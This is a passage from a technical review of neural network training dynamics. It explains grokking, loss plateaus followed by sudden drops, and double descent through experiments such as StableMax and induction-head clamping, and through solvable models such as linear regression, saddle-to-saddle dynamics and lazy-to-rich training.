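Networks trained on arithmetic grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues explain this by how a network represents the numbers internally. A network that treats them as unrelated symbols needs much larger weights to fit the arithmetic table than one that has learned their order. In their transformer, the weight norm grew during memorisation, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When they held the norm at 0.8 times the standard starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

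"Not All Explanations" treats these results as evidence that grokking outside arithmetic is synthetic, since it requires starting weights much larger than usual. That is a fair objection when asking how often grokking happens in practice. But the experiments are still a good test of the weight-norm account, which correctly predicted that changing two particular settings would produce the delay.

### Models that are not neural networks

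Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found a delay even in linear regression, which has no layers and no internal representation to learn. The setup was more carefully arranged than in any of the other cases. The training set had two points. Each input had one useful number and three distracting ones calculated from it, and the starting weights were 0.0005 on the useful number and 0.9 on each of the others. Training accuracy rose early, but test accuracy lagged until between 1,000 and 2,000 passes through the data and did not always reach 100%.

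Miller and colleagues also saw a delay in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from a probability distribution over functions, even with typical initialisation. Neither the regression nor the Gaussian processes grokked without a penalty on complexity, such as weight decay. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking can occur wherever a search trades off error against complexity and low error is easier to reach first.

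They also lengthened the delay on purpose by adding between 10 and 40 random bits, unrelated to the answer, to the inputs of six small arithmetic tasks. The delay between fitting and generalising grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. These bits give a network extra ways to tell the training examples apart, and it has to learn to ignore the bits before it can handle new examples.

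### Depth, architecture and model size

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table, for a range of prime clock sizes. The smallest models failed to learn. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, and still larger ones memorised first and generalised later.

A model with enough capacity to memorise its training examples does not necessarily grok. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorising half of the division table for a 97-hour clock takes about 31,000 bits, so a model with about 39,000 parameters should have room for it. But models well above this estimated size still generalised immediately, without memorising first.

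Song and Ye instead proposed a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long each model took to fit a table of the same size with random answers, which it can only memorise, and how long it took to generalise on the real table. Larger models did both faster, but memorising time fell more steeply with model size, so the two curves crossed. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at the crossing point predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.988), but overestimated those sizes by about 48%. As they acknowledge, the measured generalisation time also includes any memorising in the same run.

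According to the fitted curves, the two times should stop crossing for primes above about 168, so no model of any size should grok consistently there. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking above that cutoff, across the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The cutoff was approximate, but the range of model sizes that grokked did narrow as the tables grew.

The crossing point remained a useful guide when they changed the weight decay, learning rate, share of training data or arithmetic operation, though the size of its error varied. They obtained only two usable comparisons for depth and five for the scale of the starting weights, which they call inconclusive. They also cite a 2026 study in which Manir and Rupa varied the architecture, optimiser and regularisation and found that grokking depends substantially on the training protocol. Nanda and colleagues saw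 some grokking in two-layer transformers as well as one-layer ones. There is therefore good evidence that grokking occurs across architectures, but nobody has yet established how it changes with depth.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

A network's last step usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of answer i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(zⱼ). Suppose there are three possible answers and the network gives the correct one a score of 9 and the others −9. For every 1 that the correct answer contributes to the sum, the two wrong answers together add about 0.00000003. The standard 32-bit number format rounds 1.00000003 to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is its slope with respect to the correct answer's score.

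Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They found that in networks trained on modular addition without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. With 64-bit numbers, the collapse came later and test accuracy improved further. With small training sets, it came before test accuracy had improved at all, which made grokking seem impossible without weight decay.

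The scores become so large because, once a network answers every training example correctly, scaling them all up by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. In many networks, enlarging the weights has this effect. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted its data, the updates pointed largely in this direction, especially in the last layer. In their view, this growth causes the delay, and the collapse can make it permanent.

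They tested the two parts of the explanation separately. Their first fix, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The scores 9, −9 and −9 become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer gets a probability of 98% and the network can still learn from the example. With StableMax, a fully connected network trained on 40% of the addition table, which had been stuck at chance level, grokked without weight decay. Its weight norm rose substantially during grokking, so the falling norm that Liu and colleagues observed isn't necessary.

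Their second fix kept the softmax unchanged and removed from each update the part that only rescales the current weights. With this optimiser, called ⊥Grad, networks generalised without first overfitting, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. In another experiment, they replaced the usual input, which gives each of the 113 numbers its own slot, with a random 14-bit string for each number. This made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together, so modular addition produces grokking only under some encodings of the numbers.

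StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding errors. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, kept the ordinary loss and computed it more accurately. With weight decay on a 31-hour clock, all five of their networks grokked sooner and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% with the standard code. Without weight decay, for a² + b² on a 97-hour clock, accuracy with the standard code reached 61% before a spike in the loss reduced it to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected code reached 85%. Networks still grokked after the correction, so rounding errors can slow or disrupt grokking but do not cause it.

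Prieto and colleagues suspect that such spikes sometimes rescue a network from collapse. This would explain why some networks grok without weight decay, and it may apply to the original division run. Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to a late change from lazy to rich training, and their explanation covers shallow networks that grok without weight decay when trained with squared error. Inflating the scores does not keep lowering squared error, because the scores overshoot their targets.

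### What recurs and what the experimenter arranged

| System | What the experimenter arranged | A change that removed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, transformer (Nanda and colleagues) | 30% of the table, weight decay | 60% or more of the table |
| Digits, fully connected (Liu and colleagues) | 1,000 images, enlarged starting weights | standard starting weights |
| Film reviews, recurrent (Liu and colleagues) | 1,000 reviews, starting weights × 6 | standard starting weights |
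| Molecules, graph network (Liu and colleagues) | 200 molecules, starting weights × 3 | standard starting weights |
| Linear regression (Miller and colleagues) | two training points, lopsided starting weights, weight decay | no weight decay |
| Addition, fully connected (Prieto and colleagues) | 40% of the table, StableMax | compact inputs |
| Division, transformer (Song and Ye) | half the table, a large enough model | a smaller model |

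Every system in the table had few training examples for its size and could quickly fit them in a way that failed on new ones. Something also kept changing each model after it had fitted the data. This was usually weight decay, but with StableMax it was the loss itself, and in the molecule run nobody identified it. Only experiments outside modular arithmetic used enlarged or lopsided starting weights. In the arithmetic experiments, the experimenters gave every number a separate symbol and trained the model on just enough of the arithmetic table for it to learn from. These choices are less conspicuous because they look like part of the task.

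Which systems count as grokking also depends on how long a delay the definition requires. In Power and colleagues' division run, generalising took about a thousand times as long as fitting. Miller and colleagues require only a non-trivial gap and accept gradual rises as well as sharp ones. Song and Ye say a model groks consistently if, in all ten repetitions, test accuracy reaches 98% at least one pass through the data after training accuracy reaches 99%.

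## Loss recorded during training: plateaus and sudden drops

Grokking requires a fixed set of training examples, because it is a delay between fitting those examples and doing well on others. A plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss can also occur when every training step uses a new batch and examples almost never repeat. The network then has nothing to memorise, and its training loss also estimates its test loss, so the plateau does not depend on a gap between the two.

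Barak and colleagues produced both behaviours with one task. When they trained networks on fresh examples, the error stayed on a plateau and then dropped. When they reused a limited training set, networks could fit it first and generalise much later.

### Parities and the weights that grow unseen

That task was sparse parity, where the label is the product of k of the n entries. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 ways to choose the positions. Finding two of the right positions doesn't help predict the label, because the third entry is +1 as often as −1, so the product of the other two matches the label half the time. The error can therefore stay flat while a network is getting closer to the answer.

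It is less obvious how gradient descent finds the positions. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradients favour the right positions from the beginning, because of what they call a Fourier gap. They rejected the explanation that random variation between batches changes the weights until the right combination turns up by chance. A search of that kind would be no nearer to success after 10,000 failed steps than at the start.

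A single unit is enough to show the idea. Let its output be σ(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the entries and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the loss rewards agreement between the output and the label y, the slope for weight wᵢ is

∂L/∂wᵢ = −E[y · xᵢ · σ′(w·x)]

Here E is the average over all strings, and σ′ is 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. Since xᵢ is +1 or −1, its square is 1, so multiplying y by xᵢ removes that entry from the product if position i is relevant, leaving k − 1 entries, and adds it otherwise, giving k + 1. For suitable starting weights, σ′ correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights move faster. The Fourier gap is the difference in strength between the two correlations.

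With n = 51, k = 2 and equal positive starting weights, the formula gives a slope of about −0.056 for each of the two relevant weights and about +0.001 for each of the other 49. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights 49 times as fast as it lowers the others. With k = 4, the slopes for the relevant weights are only about 0.001 in size, so the signal is harder to distinguish from the noise of a random batch. The experiments broadly agree with this. On small problems, the number of steps needed to learn grew as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k. That number is close to the theoretical minimum for algorithms that learn from noisy averages over the data.

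The Fourier gap would explain why the relevant weights gradually separate from the rest during the plateau. But the calculation covers only one simple unit at its starting weights, while Barak and colleagues saw the plateau and drop in a wide range of architectures, including transformers. A similar loss curve in a transformer may therefore have a different cause.

### A transformer that repeats itself

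Gopalani and Hu examined plateaus in transformers more closely. Their main task was a moving-window sum. Each sequence contains 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, a separator and then 16 answers. The first answer copies the first number, and each later answer is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. For example, if the numbers begin 3, 5, 16, the answers begin 3, 8, 4. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on 256 new sequences at every step, without weight decay.

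Earlier research suggested that the softmax inside attention causes sudden learning, because its gradients can become very small. Gopalani and Hu therefore used linear attention, which omits the softmax. The plateau still appeared, though it lasted longer with the softmax restored. It also appeared with more layers, more heads and stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

On the plateau, the network had often solved an easy part of the task already:

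| Task | Partial solution during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | the first answer, which is a copy |
| Running total | the first answer, which is a copy |
| Adding two numbers of up to four digits | the leading digit, 0 or 1 |
| Reordering a list by a given permutation | the right items in the wrong order |
| Counting how often each item occurs | one value repeated almost throughout |

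The other answers were mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps of training on the moving-window sum, roughly 80% of the network's answers equalled the next one, compared with only about 6% of the correct answers. The network did not learn this repetition from its data. In the running-total task, no input is zero, so consecutive totals always differ. The network did not repeat answers in adjacent positions there, but it still used only a few different values in each sequence.

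As the answers became repetitive, the network's hidden states also became similar. A hidden state is the list of numbers from which a transformer reads its answer at a given position. Gopalani and Hu compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity, excluding the first answer, rose to about 0.95 early in training. Hidden states this close to parallel tend to produce the same answer. The similarity was absent at the start of training. It arose in the attention layer, since the hidden states were nearly parallel after that layer but not before it.

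Repetition may be the easiest thing for a transformer to learn. When Gopalani and Hu changed the task so that every answer was a copy of the first input, the loss had no noticeable plateau, though accuracy still paused briefly. A single gradient step raised the average similarity to about 0.5.

### Changing the length of the plateau

To compute a moving-window sum, the network has to attend to the right two inputs for each answer. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the right positions rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the accuracy did. Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling, this share rose markedly and the repetition began to decline.

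To test whether attention was slowing the network's learning, in one set of runs they multiplied the attention on the right positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the network converge sooner, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau and increased repetition.

In other runs, they copied parts of a fully trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau largely disappeared when they supplied both the embeddings, which encode the input symbols, and the weights that decide where attention goes. It remained when they supplied only the embeddings, or the trained layer that processes each position after attention. On this task, then, learning where to attend accounted for much of the plateau.

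The interventions changed the plateau, the repetition and the similarity of the hidden states together, so they don't show whether near-parallel hidden states slow learning down or merely accompany slow learning. They also don't explain why the right attention pattern takes so long to learn, which Gopalani and Hu leave to future work.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines plateaus in a different task, predicting cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by fixed local rules. The length of the plateau depended mainly on the size of each state of the automaton and the length of the trajectory, the series of states in a training sequence. Other settings that were expected to make the task harder usually did not affect the plateau's length. Longer trajectories could shorten the plateau at first, because they contained more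 information, but past some length they extended it. In the hardest settings, the plateau lasted for all 10,000 steps of training, so the curves do not show whether the loss would have dropped later.

### Induction heads and a drop made of interacting parts

If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence and A appears again, B is often a good guess for the next item. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction, using a head in an earlier layer that records at each position which item came just before. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position where A was recorded and copies the item there, B, to the output. In 2022, Olsson and co-workers reported that language models form these heads during a short period of training, when they also become much better at using earlier text.

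That coincidence doesn't show that one change caused the other. Olsson and co-workers tested the link by building the earlier head's contribution into the architecture, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition sooner.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how these heads form in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyse part by part. Each sequence showed the network two images of written characters, each followed by its label, then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. Labels came from a set of five and changed at random between sequences, so the network could find the answer only in the sequence itself.

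The loss first settled at log 2, about 0.69, and accuracy at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the network had learned to pick one of the two labels it was shown, but not to tell which one matched. Then the loss dropped and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network did equally well on unseen characters and unseen pairs of labels, and training and test loss fell together, so this was not grokking.

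To explain the suddenness, Singh and colleagues start from a model in which the output is a product of three parts. In the simplest version, each part is a single number whose product should be 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

With a, b and c all at 0.1, the loss is 0.499. It is still 0.383 when each reaches 0.5, but only 0.037 when each reaches 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to a is −bc(1 − abc), so a grows slowly while b and c are small, and about 22 times as fast when all three are 0.5 as when they are 0.1. If b and c are already 1, the slope is −(1 − a), and a approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve with no plateau. In the full model, the plateau comes from a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some directions.

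They then looked for such parts in the real network by clamping, which means holding some of its internal activations at ideal values from the start of training while the rest of the network learns. They kept only one head in the second layer. The drop took about 200,000 steps when the network had to learn everything, and about 75,000 when they supplied the whole output of the first layer. When they also supplied the matching step, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. The curve was also nearly exponential when they supplied the first layer and the copying step, leaving only the match to be learned.

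Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's record of the previous item, the match, and the copy. The network can learn each part smoothly when the others are in place, but the total loss falls only when all three work together, so the drop behaves like the product abc rather than a sum of gradual changes.

The contributions of this network's eight second-layer heads do add up. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and keeping only that head gave 98% accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes the sharp transition to the combined effect of many such heads. But a network trained with only one of the heads still went through a plateau and a sudden drop, somewhat later, so adding up heads can make learning faster but can't be the reason for the sharpness.

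Training with more character classes or more labels delayed the drop, and the two delays look much the same in the total loss. Clamping also separated these delays, showing that more classes slowed the learning of only the matching step, while more labels slowed only the copying step.

### One shape, several causes

The number of plateaus a researcher finds depends partly on the definition. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) studies networks that receive their error signals through fixed random connections. It counts a plateau only if the smoothed loss stays for at least 50 steps within 3% of the loss from always giving the same prediction, and accuracy is at most 5 percentage points above the share of the most common class. This rule would exclude the flat stretch in the induction-head experiment, where the network was already well above chance, and any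 other plateau on which a network has solved a substantial part of its task.

Loss plateaus can have unrelated causes. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) traces early plateaus in pretraining to large learning rates combined with too short a warmup, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises. Training begins in a sharply curved region of the loss, where large steps are unstable, and later moves to a flatter one. This kind of plateau reflects the size of the steps, so better attention in one head would not obviously shorten it.

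The loss can also plateau because the network's output is too weak to affect it. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves, for an idealised network, that useful features can form while the loss is still flat if the output layer's scale is small enough. In one worked case, the theorem guarantees the features by step 13, but guarantees a drop in the loss of only 3% of the target's variance by step 6,091. Most of the plateau in such a run comes after the network has begun to learn the features. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the relevant weights are still growing during the plateau.

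*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives an explanation that partly overlaps with that of Singh and colleagues. It reduces a task of the kind induction heads solve to two adjustable numbers: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous item, and how strongly the second layer attends to matches. The calculated loss is flat when both are near zero and drops sharply when both reach about 1. In both explanations, the drop depends on parts working together. But the calculation assumes that the remaining weights adjust almost at once, whereas Singh and colleagues found that copying is a third part whose slow learning can delay the drop.

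Different networks show a plateau followed by a drop, but the loss curve alone doesn't identify what else they have in common. Interventions can distinguish between possible causes. If scaling the attention changes the length of the plateau, attention is part of the cause. The same reasoning applies to a longer warmup or a larger output scale.

A smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden changes during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the sudden formation of induction heads in language models appears as only a small bump in the total loss, and most transitions are too small to see there. If a network learns many separate abilities, each abruptly but at a different time, their average loss can still fall smoothly.

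## Solvable models that reproduce the three behaviours

Interventions on a network can show which of its parts a plateau depends on, but calculating how long the plateau should last, or how high an error peak should rise, requires a model simple enough to solve. Such models exist for all three behaviours, and some can be solved in a few lines of algebra. They leave out most of what a real network does, so a match between a model's curve and a network's is only a first step towards an explanation.

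### The error peak in linear regression

We fit a linear regression with p inputs to n training examples by least squares. When p is larger than n, we take the exact fit with the smallest norm. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is x·β plus noise of variance σ², where β is the vector of true coefficients. The excess error is the expected squared test error minus σ², the part no model can avoid. With these inputs, it equals the expected squared distance between the fitted coefficients and β.

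Below the threshold the fitted coefficients are right on average, so all the excess error comes from noise. Regression can learn one input's coefficient only from the part of its n recorded values that the other p − 1 inputs cannot reproduce. That part lies in n − p + 1 dimensions, and its squared length is a sum of n − p + 1 squared Gaussian draws. The variance of the coefficient is σ² divided by this squared length. On average, the reciprocal of the squared length is 1/(n − p − 1), and adding up all p coefficients gives

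excess error = σ²p/(n − p − 1), for p < n − 1

Above the threshold, the smallest-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. It misses the part of β outside that space, which on average is a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared norm. For the noise, examples and inputs exchange roles in the argument above. The result is

excess error = σ²n/(p − n − 1) + ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), for p > n + 1

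When p is within 1 of n, the expected error is infinite. The middle column of the table uses these formulas with n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1.

| Inputs used, p | Excess error, new problem at each p | Excess error, one fixed problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 2.79 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 42.62 |
| 105 | 25.05 | 44.19 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 2.27 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. In a typical direction, the squared components of the 100 training inputs add up to about 100, and the fitted slope has a variance of 0.01σ². When p is close to n, there is usually some direction in which they add up to far less. If the sum is 0.1, the variance of the slope is 10σ². New inputs vary as much in that direction as in any other, so the full error in the slope contributes to the test error. Far above the threshold, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular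 to each other, so the sum is no longer small in any direction they span.

Each row of the middle column is a different problem, however, because the labels depend on 50 inputs at p = 50 and on 200 at p = 200, with the same total norm. When an engineer widens a network, the task stays fixed. It also stays fixed in the right-hand column, where the labels always depend equally on 400 inputs and the model receives only p of them. The omitted inputs are independent of the others, so they act as extra noise. If they carry a share m of ‖β‖² = 1, the first formula becomes m + (σ² + m)p/(n − p − 1), and the second changes in the same way.

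The fixed problem has a peak even without label noise. With σ² = 0 and p = 95, the excess error is still 18.87, because the model cannot express the part of the rule that depends on the missing inputs. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that wrong labels stand in for a mismatch between model and task.

Large models can predict poorly even when the error curve has a peak. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, which is lower than every entry in the table. If we lower the noise variance in the fixed problem to 0.1, the error at p = 400 is 0.78, lower than at any smaller size. Whether the second descent ends below the first therefore depends on the task and the noise, while the peak requires only a nearly square data matrix and something that acts as noise.

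### Two weights and a plateau

The smallest two-layer network has one input x and two weights. It multiplies x by u and then by v, and the correct answer is sx for some fixed s. If x has variance 1, the loss is ½(s − uv)². With very small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product a = uv follows

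da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)), where a₀ is the starting value. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

Suppose the task has two independent parts, or modes, with s = 4 and s = 1, and both products start at 0.001. The first mode reaches its halfway point at t ≈ 1.04 and the second at t ≈ 3.45. The total loss starts at about 8.5 and drops to 0.49 by t = 1.5. It is still 0.45 at t = 2 and falls to zero only later. A network with a single layer of weights has no such delay, because each weight approaches its target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, so both modes reach their halfway points at t ≈ 0.69.

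Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the mutual acceleration of layers the dynamical feedback principle. In larger linear networks, the modes are the singular vectors of the data's input-output correlation matrix, and the singular values take the place of s. Simon and colleagues credit the exact solution to Saxe and co-workers (2014). The solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights already aligned with the modes.

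When u and v are both zero, neither weight changes, although the loss is ½s². Raising both weights together lowers the loss, and raising one while lowering the other increases it, so this point is a saddle. In the example with two modes, training starts near the saddle where both products are zero, then passes close to another where the first product is 4 and the second is still zero. The loss at this second saddle is 0.5, which is the height of the plateau. Starting ten times closer to zero delays the first mode by 0.29 and the second by 1.15, which lengthens the plateau between them by 0.86.

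### From saddle to saddle in wider networks

Linear networks can learn only linear functions, so their plateaus might be irrelevant to other networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the explanation of these plateaus to convolutional networks and attention. It treats a layer as a sum of contributions from interchangeable units, which may be hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

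Suppose the gradient of the loss is zero in a narrow network. Copying one unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the original and the copy gives a wider network that computes the same function and also has zero gradient. The best one-unit solution, even if it is poor, therefore corresponds to a critical point in every wider network of the same design. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle if the wider network can achieve a lower loss.

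Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. A network with 100 matching units will behave like a network with one unit throughout training. Exact gradient descent cannot leave the set of weight settings in which these units match. Zhang and colleagues call such a set an invariant manifold. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the network moves away from a one-unit saddle, travels near the manifold of networks with two effective units, slows down near the best two-unit solution, and so on. Each plateau corresponds to a solution that a narrower network could express.

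A real network never has exactly identical units, so some mechanism must bring it near these manifolds. Zhang and colleagues identify two. In linear networks, the data cause this. The mode with the largest singular value grows fastest in every unit, so by the time the weights are sizeable, they all point in nearly the same direction.

In linear attention and other networks where a unit's response is quadratic in its weights, differences in starting values cause some units to grow much earlier than others. The simplest example is a weight that grows according to dv/dt = v². If two such weights start at 0.01 and 0.005, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller is still below 0.01. Under exponential growth, the smaller would be at 0.5 when the larger reached 1. One attention head can therefore learn part of the task while the others have barely changed.

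The two mechanisms produce similar loss curves but respond differently to interventions, and simulations agreed with the predictions. Adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus, because the leading starting values then lie closer together. Widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the singular values equal removed all but the first plateau in the linear network but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention.

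A network can go through plateaus without starting near a saddle. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights close to an invariant manifold, the loss dropped at once and then went through plateaus. With ordinary random weights, a larger starting scale made the plateaus shorter and less distinct. At intermediate scales, the network still learned roughly from simple to complex, but this was harder to see in the loss curve.

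Zhang and colleagues also expect an exception to their theory in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped alternative to replacing negative numbers with zero. They think these networks probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Because tanh is almost linear near zero, the weights first line up as in a linear network. But weights that point the same way without being equal do not form an invariant manifold for tanh, so nothing then guides the network to the next saddle.

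In one small experiment, a tanh network passed through a plateau of this type. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, trained a network with two tanh neurons to reproduce 2 tanh(x), which one neuron can represent. They trained it on 100 examples for 2 million steps, once with exact labels and once with label noise of standard deviation 0.2. In both runs, training slowed near a solution simpler than the target, and the network then approached the target. With noisy labels, it later moved away from the target and settled on a function that fitted the noise.

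Maleknia and Sato call this sequence a saddle–saddle–attractor scenario. An attractor is a state that training approaches from all nearby starting points. They prove that with noisy labels, the weights that reproduce the target are almost never a resting point of training, so "saddle" can only describe the region around them. They conjecture the order of the stages, and their simulations support it. They also prove that, with high probability, a single solution minimises the training loss, if solutions that differ only by swapped neurons or flipped signs count as the same. That theorem requires bounded weights and at least as many examples as parameters, so it does not cover the overparameterised networks in which grokking occurs. In their noisy run, long training increases the test error, the reverse of grokking.

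Proofs for other nonlinear networks cover only parts of training. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* studies targets that depend on a few of d inputs. It conjectures that the learning time grows roughly as d^L or d², whichever is larger, where the leap L measures how many new inputs the network has to discover at once. The product of three inputs has a leap of 3. If the target also contains the first input alone and the product of the first two, the network can find the inputs one at a time, and the leap is 1. With d = 50, this reduces the estimate from 125,000 to 2,500, ignoring constants. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks on Gaussian data, with extra assumptions about how training runs.

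*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses how training escapes the first saddle in deep networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as the others, so at least twice as large at layer 16. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, prove that a network starting close enough to a certain kind of later saddle stays near it for a long time, while its small weights remain small and converge in direction. In their experiments, training then approached another such saddle, but they could not prove that it must. They describe the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

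### Lazy and rich training

Most of the plateau models start from small weights. Other starting conditions can produce a different kind of training, and one explanation of grokking is that a network switches from one kind to the other.

We return to the two-weight network, with both weights starting at 1. We subtract its starting output, so that it initially predicts zero, and multiply the result by a constant α. To learn a target of s = 1, the product uv has to rise from 1 to 1 + 1/α. With α = 100, each weight only has to reach about 1.005. This is lazy training, in which the internal features barely move from their starting values. With α = 0.1, each weight has to reach about 3.3. This is rich training, in which the features change substantially.

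In lazy training, the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

For each input, the slopes ∇f(x; θ₀) are fixed numbers, so training amounts to linear regression with those slopes as inputs. The analysis of the error peak applies in outline, with the number of parameters in place of p, though the slopes are not independent Gaussian draws. The network's predictions depend on the neural tangent kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on x changes the output for x′.

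The same network can train in either way. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and co-workers in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss fell. As a network grows wider, training becomes lazy in the limit if theorists divide the output by the square root of the width, but the network keeps learning features if they divide by the width itself.

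Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a grokking network first fits its training data with its initial features and only later learns features that generalise. They expect generalisation to lag behind fitting when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task, training begins in the lazy regime, and there is enough data for the network to generalise eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

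A small linear network can go through the whole sequence. Its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and the true answer is x₁, so the second input is irrelevant. The only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any products a₁ = u₁v₁ and a₂ = u₂v₂ with 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 fit it. If u₁ and u₂ start at 10, and v₁ and v₂ at 0, the large weights hardly move during training and the small ones change in proportion to the inputs, giving a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.4. These values fit the training example exactly, but the squared error on new inputs of variance 1 is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2.

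Without weight decay, training ends there. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant for each pair, so the large weights stay large. Nam and colleagues also use this conservation law. Weight decay gradually removes the difference. With a decay of 0.001 per unit of time, the network fits its example to within 1% by t = 0.01. The test error then stays near 0.2 for a long time, falls to half that at about t = 2,700 and reaches 0.01 at about t = 4,000, as the products approach 1 and 0. The delay grows as ln(U)/λ, where U is the starting size of the large weights and λ is the decay. Liu and colleagues found a rule of the same form for weight norms. If u₁ and u₂ start at 0.1 instead, the test error is already about 0.003 when the network fits the example, so there is no delay.

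The example meets all three of Kumar and colleagues' conditions. The training input points partly towards the distraction, a second training example in another direction would have determined both coefficients, and the large starting weights make training lazy. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a more general version, in which training quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

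The account also holds in tests on nonlinear networks. Nam and colleagues show results from Kumar's group in which lowering the output multiplier removed the delay, both in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. They also report that Kunin and co-workers shortened the delay in a transformer by increasing the later layers' initial weights, which concentrates learning in the earlier layers. Because these experiments change how lazily training begins, they are better evidence for the account than a match between predicted and observed curves.

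### Delays without new features

The regression by Miller and colleagues, described earlier, grokked although it had no features to learn. An even simpler linear model also groks. Its training inputs vary only in x₁, the true answer is x₁, and the coefficient of x₂ starts at 3. The model soon fits the training data, but on new inputs where x₂ also varies, with variance 1, its squared error is 9. Only weight decay shrinks the coefficient of x₂, so with a decay of 0.001 the error takes until t ≈ 2,300 to fall to 0.09. The model is linear in its parameters, so it never leaves the lazy regime.

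Weight decay isn't essential either. In the direction discussed earlier, the squares of the 100 inputs add up to 0.1, an average of 0.001 per example. An initial error of 1 in its coefficient therefore adds 0.001 to the training error and 1 to the test error. Gradient descent corrects this coefficient at a rate of 0.001, which takes thousands of units of time, while coefficients in directions of ordinary size settle within a few. With exact labels, the test error therefore falls long after the training error has become small.

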